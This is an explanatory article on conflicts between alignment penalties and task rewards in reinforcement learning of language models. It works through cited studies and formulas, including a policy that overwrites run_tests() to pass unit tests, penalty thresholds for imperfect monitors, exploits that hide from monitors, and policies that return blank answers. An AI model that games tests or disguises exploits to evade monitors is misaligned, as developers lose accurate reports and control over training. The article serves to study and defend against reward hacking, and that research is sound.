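# When alignment objectives and task rewards conflict during training

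## What does it mean for an alignment objective and a task reward to conflict?

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, a program or another model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is meant to measure how well a response does the task, but it is rarely a perfect measure, and some responses earn a high score without doing the task. Developers also train models to be honest, to refuse harmful requests and not to cheat, often in the same run or shortly before or after it. As a result, one part of training can raise the probability of a response that another part lowers.

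A coding experiment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) is a small and fairly clean example of this structure. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems. Training gives a reward of 3.0 when the submitted program passes its unit tests (short checks of what the program outputs) and 0.5 when the code compiles. A function called run_tests() runs the checks, but the model's code can replace it by defining a function with the same name. A program that does this passes the tests regardless of what it computes. Some runs add a second signal from a monitor that examines each response. When the monitor flags cheating, training either gives a negative reward or drops the response.

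The *policy* is the model, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible responses. The *task reward*, which many papers call the proxy reward, is what the model receives for passing tests. The *true reward* measures whether the program really solves the problem. Overwriting run_tests() is an *exploit*, and learning to produce exploits is *reward hacking*. The *alignment objective* is the signal that discourages cheating.

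*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple arithmetic puzzle to show how an exploit can be told from an honest success. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it can edit both the file that states the puzzle and the file that tests the answer. A response is a hack exactly when the test passes and the arithmetic is wrong. The arithmetic is easy to check, so the researchers know the true reward of every response while keeping it out of training. Most real tasks have no such check. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the true objective as unobserved. It defines reward hacking over the whole policy, as optimisation that shifts probability towards responses that score well while performance on the true objective gets worse.

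### From scores to updates

A gradient lists, for each of the model's parameters, the rate at which some quantity changes when that parameter changes slightly. In the basic update described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the trainer takes the gradient of a response's log-probability, which is the direction that makes the response more likely, and multiplies it by a number that rates the response. A positive number makes the response more likely, and a negative number makes it less likely. The number is usually the *advantage*, which is how much better the response scored than comparable ones.

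Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes and that Wong and colleagues use, gets the advantage by direct comparison. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward μ from each reward R, and divides by the group's standard deviation σ:

A = (R − μ) / σ

Every token in a response receives the same advantage. Wong and colleagues sample sixteen responses per prompt, but four are enough for an example. Suppose the policy writes four programs for one problem, and we count only the 3.0 reward for passing.

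| Response | Task reward | Advantage | Reward with a penalty of 3 for the exploit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program, correct | 3 | +1.00 | 3 | +1.73 |
| Honest program, wrong | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Program that overwrites the tests | 3 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Another honest program, wrong | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |

The task reward alone reinforces the exploit exactly as much as the correct program. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with pass-or-fail rewards, the update points from the average failing response towards the average passing one. Here the average passing response is half honest solution and half exploit. GRPO pushes hardest towards the exploit on harder problems where honest attempts fail. If they all fail, the exploit is the only response that scores, and its advantage rises to +1.73.

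A group whose members all score the same produces no update, because every reward equals the mean. If all four programs overwrite the tests and the monitor catches all four, the penalty lowers every score by the same amount and the advantages stay at zero. The penalty therefore has an effect only in groups where at least one program does something else. If a policy exploits 99% of the time, about 85% of its groups of sixteen will consist entirely of exploits (0.99 to the sixteenth power). A penalty introduced after the exploit has taken over therefore affects few groups, however large the penalty is.

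Many set-ups, including that of Wong and colleagues, also penalize the policy for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model (a "KL penalty"). The penalty applies even when the policy drifts towards good solutions, and Lambert notes that training for reasoning increasingly leaves it out.

### Where an alignment objective can enter

*DeepSeekMath* divides a training method into its data source, its reward function, and the algorithm that turns rewards into updates. An alignment objective can enter through any of these, and its effect depends largely on whether it is ever applied to outputs that use the exploit.

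The most direct way to add an alignment objective is to include a reward term for it on the same responses that the task reward scores. Khalifa and colleagues give a reward of 1 to a response that passes the test honestly, 1 − p to one that passes by tampering, and 0 to one that fails, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The two signals merge into one number before the trainer computes any advantage, so only their net value affects training. This method makes the trade-off explicit, but its weakness is that someone has to supply a monitor that recognises the exploit.

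A developer can instead add a separate loss or separate data on other prompts, such as polite, harmless chat or dangerous requests that the model should refuse. Both objectives then update the same parameters, but they apply to different responses. Training on the chat examples makes those answers more likely, but it doesn't directly penalise a program that overwrites tests, because the chat data contains no such programs. Any effect on the exploit has to come from generalisation between two quite different kinds of prompt, which may not happen.

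Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show fairly directly, in *Conditional misalignment*, that good data on one kind of prompt can leave behaviour on another kind largely unchanged. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary helpful chat and code with undisclosed security flaws. On standard test questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. When the system prompt asked for the answer inside a Python template, 22.3% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. However, this was supervised fine-tuning with no task reward, and the researchers measured broad bad behaviour, not the writing of insecure code itself.

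A constraint treats the alignment objective as a limit rather than as part of the reward. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes Safe RLHF as maximising expected reward while keeping expected harm below a threshold d. In practice, the trainer maximises reward − λ(cost − d), where cost measures harm, and adjusts the multiplier λ during training. At any one step, the constraint therefore works like a penalty, but its weight changes between steps. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy could keep its overall exploit rate under 1% and still exploit on every prompt of some rare type. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later variants, including one that replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee.

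If the trainer filters the exploit out of the group of four and recomputes the advantages, the remaining values are +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. Training then neither reinforces nor discourages the exploit directly, but any exploit the filter misses still receives the full reward.

The last possibility is to put the alignment objective in a different stage of training. An earlier stage influences which responses the policy tries, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy samples. Khalifa and colleagues found that an earlier stage can also make cheating more likely. They fine-tuned models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, of which roughly 1.2% happened to cheat. Several models that had not exploited the tests under reinforcement learning alone then did so within about a hundred steps. In a later stage, the task reward no longer competes with the alignment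 objective, but training uses only that stage's prompts and may not fix behavior on others. When Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chat examples, misaligned answers still appeared on prompts with coding cues.

### Conflict and interference

People use "conflict" for two situations that call for different remedies. In a real conflict, the alignment objective forbids the behaviour that gets the highest task reward. In interference, one response could satisfy both goals, but training for one makes the model worse at the other because both depend on the same parameters.

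Whether an alignment objective and a task reward conflict depends on what the policy can currently do as well as on the reward table. In the coding case, a correct program earns the same 3.0 as a program that overwrites the tests, so a perfect programmer would face no conflict. But Wong and colleagues put the solve rate at about 35% around the time hacking breaks out, so an exploit that works every time earns far more on average than an honest attempt. In their medical chat environment, agreeing with the physician's reference answer earns 1.0 and going along with the patient's wrong diagnosis earns 0.5, so flattery earns less than a correct answer but more than an honest guess that turns out wrong. A conflict of this kind can fade as the model improves or the problems get easier.

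Lu and Jiang (2026) provide the clearest evidence of interference in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. They trained small models to answer mathematics questions correctly, concisely and clearly, and an answer can be all three. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy still fell from its peak under nearly every method they tried, while conciseness and clarity improved. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the same procedure improved all three under eight of ten methods. Only the model differed, so the goals alone cannot have caused the drop in accuracy.

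*The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) says that sharing parameters can hurt when objectives are poorly aligned (conflict) or when shared capacity runs short (interference). One way to separate the two is to imagine a model with unlimited capacity, in which learning one thing never disturbs another. Only a real conflict would remain, because the two signals would still disagree about the same response. By this test, much of what the safety literature measures as conflict looks like interference. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026), for instance, compares safety gradients from harmful prompts only with utility gradients from general benchmark questions. These gradients may well point in opposing directions, but a model can refuse the harmful prompts and also answer the benchmark questions.

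Lu and Jiang also derive a rule that covers both situations. For a small enough training step, an objective improves if its score covaries positively with the score being maximised, across the policy's own responses, and degrades if the covariance is negative. If the four programs in the table are equally likely, and honesty is scored 1 for an honest program and 0 for the exploit, the covariance of honesty with the task reward is −0.375, so training on the task reward alone makes the policy less honest. With the penalty of 3, the covariance becomes about +0.19, and honesty improves. The covariance depends on the policy's current responses, so its sign can flip later in the same run even if the reward stays the same.

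### Suppressed, hidden, unstable

An exploit is *suppressed* when it disappears in every context tested. The tests should include difficult contexts, such as when the loophole is still open, when the monitor is off, and when prompts closely resemble the training prompts. No list of contexts is complete, so a suppressed exploit may still appear in contexts no one has tested. This standard is stricter than some experiments use. Wong and colleagues count a model as reward hacking when exploits outnumber correct responses or when its output has degenerated. A model with one exploit for every two correct programs would not count as reward hacking by their definition, but its exploit would not be suppressed. Experiments should track the true reward alongside the exploit rate, because a policy can stop cheating by ceasing to do anything useful. Khalifa and colleagues found that a strict warning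 in the prompt reduced hacking but also reduced the true reward to zero.

An exploit is *hidden* when it persists in cases the alignment objective does not cover. The evidence is a low exploit rate on the checks used in training and a high rate elsewhere. The high rate can occur on a certain type of prompt, as with the Python template. Bad behaviour that depends on such resemblance to the training context is called *conditional misalignment*. The exploit can also take a form that the monitor fails to flag. Detecting this requires a measurement independent of the monitor, like the arithmetic check in Countdown-Code, because otherwise a hidden exploit and a suppressed one produce the same records.

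The outcome is *unstable* when the exploit's rate swings during training, between runs that differ only in their random seed, or after a small change in the weight on the alignment objective. Detecting any of this takes more than a single final model. Wong and colleagues run each configuration ten times and report the share of runs that end in hacking, which is more informative than an average. A mean exploit rate of 30% could come from three runs at 100% and seven at zero, which is unstable, or from ten runs at a steady 30%, which would be a stable compromise, though one few developers would want. If the exploit simply stays common and visible, the alignment objective has failed and no special term is needed. "Unstable" applies to a whole run or a set of runs, unlike "suppressed" and "hidden", which describe a policy at one point in training. For example, a run is unstable if the exploit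 is suppressed at step 100 but returns by step 300.

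## How large must a penalty be before honest work pays better than the exploit?

A penalty deters an exploit only if it reverses the comparison that made the exploit attractive. Take a single problem on which an exploit always earns a task reward of 1, while an honest attempt earns 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise. The monitor flags an exploit with probability q and an honest attempt with probability f, its false-positive rate. Every flagged response loses L. On average,

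exploit = 1 − qL

honest attempt = s − fL

Honest work pays better when s − fL > 1 − qL, which rearranges to

L(q − f) > 1 − s

The left side is the expected extra penalty for using the exploit, and the right side is the extra task reward from it.

Suppose the monitor catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts. If the policy solves the problem one time in five, L must exceed 0.8/0.8 = 1. At exactly 1, both options average 0.1. If the policy never solves the problem, L must exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25. The thresholds rise quickly as the monitor gets worse:

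| Honest success rate s | q = 0.9, f = 0.1 | q = 0.5, f = 0.1 | q = 0.2, f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 10 |

These figures are multiples of the task reward. In Wong and colleagues' coding set-up, the reward is 3.0 and the solve rate is about 35%, so the penalty would have to exceed 3 × 0.65 = 1.95 with a perfect monitor and about 2.44 with the 90%/10% monitor.

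### Hard problems and weak monitors

The threshold is highest where s is lowest, so the exploit has the greatest advantage on problems the policy cannot solve. A training set mixes problems with very different success rates, but the same penalty applies to all of them. With L = 1 and the better monitor, honest work has the higher expected reward only on problems the policy solves more than 20% of the time. Such a penalty could greatly reduce the average exploit rate and still leave the exploit as the best response to every very hard problem.

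*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) derives a similar condition for an agent that is unsure which tasks it can solve. In its model, honest work, cheating and concealment each slightly reduce the agent's return, and a detected cheat forfeits the task reward. With the paper's example values, honest work beats concealed cheating only when the agent thinks a task has less than an 8% chance of being unsolvable. The paper then adds a fine on top of the lost reward. To make concealed cheating worse than giving up on an unsolvable task, the fine must exceed 8.7 times the task reward if the monitor never flags honest behaviour, and 17.4 times if it flags 5% of honest behaviour. Those figures imply a monitor that catches about one concealed cheat in ten, for which the simple rule above gives total penalties of 10 and 20 times the task reward. The values are illustrative and don't come from a training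 run, but they show that a 5% false-positive rate can double the required fine when detection is poor.

When q equals f, the left side of the rule is zero and no penalty helps. The monitor then reduces the expected reward for exploits and honest attempts by the same amount, so the exploit's expected reward remains 1 − s higher. If q is below f, a larger penalty increases the exploit's advantage.

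*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) finds a closely related boundary for noisy graders under GRPO. It models training as a competition between good and bad answers and defines J as the rate at which the grader passes good answers minus the rate at which it passes bad ones. Bad answers die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative, while their share drifts if J is zero. When the researchers added artificial noise to the grading of Python problems for Qwen2.5-3B, validation accuracy switched from improving to declining as J fell below zero. Noise that left J positive mainly slowed learning.

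That reassuring finding about graders doesn't carry over to penalties. If we treat honest attempts as good answers and exploits as bad ones, the task reward alone is a grader with J = s − 1, because it passes honest attempts at rate s and always passes exploits. This J is negative on any problem where honest attempts sometimes fail. The penalty adds L(q − f), which must exceed 1 − s before training moves in the right direction, so a monitor only slightly better than chance needs a very large penalty.

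The break-even rule gives the direction of training but not its speed. In the same model, an inadequate penalty can look adequate for some time because an exploit grows slowly while it is rare. In the equation that Rad and colleagues derive, the share p of bad answers changes at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)², divided by the spread of the rewards. With s = 0.2 and no penalty, an exploit that makes up 1% of responses grows about 500 times more slowly than one that makes up half of them.

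### The cost of a very large penalty

If the monitor produces false positives, setting L far above any plausible threshold discourages honest attempts. Suppose the policy can also return a blank answer, which earns nothing and never triggers the monitor. An honest attempt beats the blank only when s exceeds fL. With f = 0.1 and L = 5, the policy does better to leave blank every problem that it solves less than half the time. Some of those blanks may be welcome, since a model probably should not pretend to solve a problem it can't, but a policy that stops attempting hard problems also stops learning to solve them.

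The rule also treats s and q as fixed, but training can change both. Even a small penalty ranks a correct honest answer above a flagged exploit, so training can raise s until the inequality holds. This may partly explain why true reward recovered when Khalifa and colleagues applied penalties as low as 0.25. By the rule, a penalty of 0.25 should favour honesty only on puzzles the policy already solves more than 75% of the time. A small penalty also leaves a flagged exploit scoring above an honest failure. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points to this problem at penalty weights of 1 or less, where exploits still got through, whereas weights of 2 and 10 suppressed them. Training can also lower q if the policy finds a form of the exploit that the monitor catches less often. In Hochberg's model, a larger fine strengthens the incentive to find one, because avoiding each detection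 is worth more.

Delay matters too when a task takes many steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* gives a closed-form bound for an agent that receives −C at every step after it enters an unsafe state. As *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) proves, safe actions are always worth more than unsafe ones if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

Here r_min and r_max are the smallest and largest ordinary rewards, γ is the discount factor (the factor by which each step of delay multiplies a reward's value), and H is the maximum number of steps between an action that makes harm unavoidable and the harm itself. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 for a lag of 10 steps and about 1.73 for a lag of 100. *ROSARL* (2023) has the agent estimate a sufficient penalty during training from the rewards and values it has encountered.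 Both methods assume that unsafe states can be recognised without error (q = 1 and f = 0 in the notation above).

### Bonuses that leave the exploit optimal

Some ethics terms cannot remove an exploit, however large they are. The reason comes from reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide a learner towards its goal. Klassen's (2016) slides illustrate a well-known problem with shaping, using a bicycle that loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 at its goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction, moving forward and then back earns a net 1 point, and the bicycle can repeat this forever without reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this happen in a more elaborate simulation in 1998, when their agent rode in circles around its starting point.

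Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer assigns a number Φ(x), called a potential, to every state x. Moving from state x to state x′ then earns the bonus

F = γΦ(x′) − Φ(x)

Such a bonus never changes which policy is optimal. To see why, follow a policy through states x₀, x₁, …, x_T and add up its discounted bonuses:

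[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + [γ²Φ(x₂) − γΦ(x₁)] + … + [γ^T Φ(x_T) − γ^(T−1) Φ(x_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(x_T) − Φ(x₀)

The intermediate terms cancel in pairs, so if the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ(x₀) remains. When an episode never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so the bonus shifts every policy's return by the same amount. As Müller and Kudenko (2025) note, this preserves the whole ordering of policies, including which one is best.

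Suppose a coding task has three states: Start, Tampered and End. From Start, the policy can submit honest work, which leads directly to End and earns 0.2 on average. It can instead edit the tests, which leads to Tampered and earns nothing, and then submit for a reward of 1. The designer considers tampering wrong, so they set the potential Φ to −5 at Tampered and 0 at the other two states. Rewards are not discounted.

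| Path | Task reward | Ethics bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start → End | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Start → Tampered → End | 1 | −5 + 5 = 0 | 1 |

The policy loses 5 when it tampers and gets the 5 back when it submits. Setting the potential to −500 would change nothing. To remove the exploit, the designer has to stop returning the 5, which leaves the tampering path with 1 − 5 = −4 and makes honest work optimal. But the 5 is then an ordinary penalty and no longer has the potential-based form.

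When a language model is trained with GRPO, a potential-based bonus cancels completely. The prompt is the starting state and the finished response is the end state, so the bonus adds −Φ(prompt) to the score of every response in the group. This uniform shift doesn't change the advantages.

In other algorithms, such a bonus can still affect the course of learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with different estimates of each action's value. An ethics bonus of this kind therefore acts like a higher starting estimate for honest actions. It could matter if training stops early or the policy never tries the exploit, but it gives no protection once the policy has tried the exploit and learned how much reward it brings.

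Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, potential-based terms are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised every transformation that preserves the optimal policies of a given task. Because they preserve these policies, none of these transformations can remove an optimal exploit either.

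An ethics penalty large enough to remove an optimal exploit must change the optimum, and it may also change honest behaviour. Suppose a policy can work honestly in two ways, and each success earns a reward of 1. The first way repairs broken test files, succeeds 60% of the time and triggers the monitor 30% of the time. The second never touches the tests, succeeds 50% of the time and triggers the monitor 5% of the time. Without a penalty, the first is better. With a penalty of 1 per trigger, the first averages 0.30 and the second 0.45, so the policy learns to leave broken tests alone. A perfect monitor would avoid this side effect because it would never penalise honest work, so the ranking of honest policies would stay the same.

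### When a large enough weight guarantees ethical behaviour

If the ethics term has to change the optimum, a designer may want a guarantee that it changes it in the right way. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, give one. Their agent has a task reward R₀ and two ethics rewards. R_N is negative when the agent violates a norm, and R_E is positive when it does something praiseworthy. They call a policy ethical if it achieves the highest possible expected total on both ethics rewards at once, and "ethical-optimal" if it also does best on the task among the ethical policies. The agent trains on a weighted sum,

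R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

and the theorem guarantees that, if at least one ethical policy exists, some finite weight w makes every optimal policy ethical-optimal.

The proof works by elimination. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies. Each unethical one scores lower on ethics than an ethical policy does, by some definite amount, so a large enough w makes it the worse choice overall. The designer takes the unethical policy that needs the largest increase and sets w above that level. In effect, w must exceed the largest value of

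(task reward gained by being unethical) / (ethics reward lost by being unethical)

Compared with honest work, the exploit gains 1 − s in task reward and adds q − f expected flags. Honest work therefore has the higher expected reward only when the penalty per flag, L, exceeds the break-even value of (1 − s)/(q − f).

To compute the weight, the algorithm first finds the convex hull, which here means the set of policies that are optimal for at least one value of w. It then picks out the ethical-optimal policy and solves for the weight at which that policy beats the others. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid game in which garbage blocks the agent's way. The agent loses 1 per step and gains 20 at its goal. Throwing the garbage at another agent costs 10 in ethics reward, and putting it in a bin earns 10. Three policies make up the relevant part of the hull, with these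 expected values from the starting state:

| Policy | Task | Norms | Praiseworthy acts | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Breaks no norm, ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Uses the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The best policy switches sharply at each boundary. With w just above 0.7, an agent trained by Q-learning, a standard method for small environments, learned to use the bin. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes the method as choosing the smallest weight that gives the guarantee. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) extends the approach to several agents learning together.

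The guarantee is exact, but it rests on assumptions that are hard to meet when training a language model. The algorithm needs a finite environment small enough to compute the hull, and nobody can list all the policies a language model might adopt. The guarantee also covers only optimal policies, and training may never reach one. The most important assumption for exploits is that the ethics reward already measures what the designer cares about. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say that they take the specification of this reward as given and solve only for how to weight it.

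Suppose instead that the ethics reward is −1 whenever an imperfect monitor flags a response. If q equals f, the exploit and honest work get the same ethics score. If these are the only two options, both count as ethical policies, and the exploit is the ethical-optimal one because it earns more task reward. The theorem still holds, but it now guarantees the wrong behaviour. A sufficiently large weight gives the ethics signal, including any flaws in it, absolute priority over the task. For example, if a blank answer never triggers the monitor, blank answers get the best possible ethics score, and such a weight makes the policy return blanks to everything.

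The moral content of that signal is also open to dispute. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) observes that this line of work came to treat all of its objectives as ethical values, including a "value of achievement" that represents the agent's own goal. On that reading, the weight ranks one ethical value above another instead of separating ethics from self-interest. Choosing that ranking requires a moral judgement, which can't be derived by computing a convex hull.

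### How rarely a reward is unhackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that an imperfect training reward must meet a demanding condition to be safe to optimise. The paper calls a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies where the first scores higher on the proxy and the second scores higher on the true reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

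Their main theorem covers all stationary policies, including those that choose actions at random, as language models do. On that set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected reward is linear. With three possible responses, a policy can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with its position giving the probability of each response. Policies with equal expected reward lie along straight lines. If the proxy's lines and the true reward's lines run at different angles, some small change to the policy always raises one expected reward and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not rule this out, because those sets still contain small regions where such a change is possible.

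In the coding example, only one penalty size can make the penalized task reward rank policies the same way as the true reward. Each response is a correct program, an honest failure or an exploit, and the true reward is 1 for a correct program and 0 for the other two. The penalized reward must therefore score exploits and honest failures equally on average, which happens when L(q − f) = 1. With q = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the penalty must be exactly 1.25, the same as the threshold for an unsolvable problem. At L = 1.1, the penalized reward is higher for a policy with 39% correct programs and 61% exploits than for one with 40% correct programs and 60% honest failures. At L = 2.5, it is higher for a policy with 45% correct programs and 55% honest failures than for an even mix of correct programs and exploits. The monitor's accuracy will also differ between problems, so no single penalty can be exactly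 right for all of them.

More proxies can be unhackable when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, every reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. In their example, a robot either cleans or skips each of three rooms, and every clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic can be hacked. It ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more together.

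The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds along every possible path of training, but it does not predict that training will go wrong. At both L = 1.1 and L = 2.5, the policy with the highest penalized reward is still the one that always writes correct programs, if the model is capable of it, and many developers would welcome a proxy that ranks honest failures above exploits. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking.

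*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to what developers worry about, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and counts optimisation as reward hacking only if the true reward ends up lower than it was under the base policy. Under this definition, a coding model that goes from solving 35% of problems to overwriting the tests every time is reward hacking, but one that goes from solving 35% to solving 50% and overwriting the tests on another 20% is not.

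## Why does adding two objectives together often pick one side instead of a compromise?

In the simplest theory, even a penalty very close to the break-even level doesn't produce a compromise, such as a model that cheats now and then.

Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its average task reward on the horizontal axis and its average ethics score on the vertical axis. An honest response scores 1 on ethics and an exploit scores 0. If honest attempts succeed 35% of the time, about the solve rate in Wong and colleagues' coding runs, the honest policy sits at (0.35, 1) and the exploiting policy at (1, 0). A policy that returns only blank answers sits at (0, 1). The honest policy dominates the blank one because it is just as ethical and earns more reward. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. On it, improving one objective always makes the other worse.

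A policy can also randomise, exploiting with probability p and otherwise working honestly. Its task reward is then 0.35 + 0.65p and its ethics score is 1 − p. As p rises from 0 to 1, these two scores trace a straight line from the honest policy to the exploiting one. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) makes the general point that mixing policies gives linear combinations of their values. Every degree of compromise is therefore possible, and all of these compromises lie on the front.

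The usual way to train on both objectives is a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results. With a weight of 1 on the task and w on ethics, the policy above scores

(0.35 + 0.65p) + w(1 − p) = 0.35 + w + (0.65 − w)p

The score is linear in p. If w is below 0.65, more exploiting always raises the score, so the best p is 1. The best p is 0 if w is above 0.65, and all values of p tie at exactly 0.65. On the plot, policies with equal scores lie along parallel straight lines, and maximising the score means moving such a line outwards as far as it can go while still touching the set of available policies. The last point it touches is one end of the front, unless the line is parallel to the front.

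*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may randomise, but this doesn't mean that training will settle on a compromise. At w = 0.65, every mixture on the line is equally optimal, so the weighted sum doesn't favour a 10% exploit rate over a 90% one.

Raising w from 0.64 to 0.66 therefore moves the optimal exploit rate from 100% to zero. The best achievable score rises only from 1.00 to 1.01, so a developer who watches the combined score could easily miss the change in behavior. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves in general that a small change in the reward changes the optimal values by a proportionally small amount. It also proves that where two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either of them the only best action.

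Xu also trained a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model with separate reward models for safety, human values and general prompts. Slightly modifying the safety reward model shifted results on a range of safety and values benchmarks, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts. These results fit the theory, but the experiment compares only one model per condition, so ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the difference.

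*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives a cleaner illustration, using small models that settle into solving problems honestly and later return to hacking. The researchers capped how many correct responses could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner the models returned to hacking, although the exploit had not changed. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct stayed honest, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer of them, still returned to the exploit.

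### How a KL penalty softens the switch

Adding the KL penalty makes the policy shift gradually as the weights on the objectives change, instead of jumping from one side to the other. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) writes the standard objective for language models as a weighted sum of rewards minus a penalty of this kind.

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y to some prompt, π₀(y) the starting model's probability, and R(y) the combined reward after any ethics penalty. Training maximises

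Σ π(y)R(y) − b Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where b sets the strength of the KL penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. Introduce a multiplier λ for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

R(y) − b(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Then solve for π(y). The terms λ and b are the same for every response, so they only affect the normalisation:

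π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/b) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all responses. As *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts, physicists and control theorists knew this form long before language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, build their analysis on this ratio. For an exploit whose net reward is Δ higher than that of honest work,

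odds of the exploit after training = starting odds × exp(Δ/b)

Suppose b is 0.05 and the starting model exploits 0.09% of the time, so its odds of exploiting are 0.0009/0.9991, or about 0.0009. A net advantage of 0.35 multiplies those odds by e^(0.35/0.05) = e⁷ ≈ 1,097. The new odds are 0.99, which means exploiting about 50% of the time. The table adds two other advantages and two other starting shares.

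| Exploit's share at the start | Δ = 0.30 | Δ = 0.35 | Δ = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4% | 10% | 23% |
| 0.09% | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 1% | 80% | 92% | 97% |

The single best policy for a given reward and b can now have an intermediate exploit rate, but that rate is very sensitive to the net advantage. When b is 0.05, a change of 0.01 in the net advantage moves a rate near 50% by about five percentage points, and a change of about 0.22 moves it from 10% to 90%. The width of this unstable zone is about 4.4b, so it shrinks in proportion to b. Xu proves a bound with the same dependence on b for entropy regularisation, which is closely related to the KL penalty but pulls the policy towards randomness instead of towards the starting model.

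GX-Chen and colleagues describe b = 0.001 as a common setting. The zone is then only 0.0044 wide, less than half a percent of the task reward. A developer who has to guess how often a monitor misses exploits can't set a penalty that precisely, so in practice the behaviour flips. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general rule that when b is small enough, any reward advantage outweighs closeness to the starting model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to expected reward itself. KL regularisation doesn't remove this pressure and can counter it only with careful tuning. The weights are also hard to change after training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) notes that with weak regularisation the policy concentrates on the best responses under the weights used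 in training, and these may be poor under any others.

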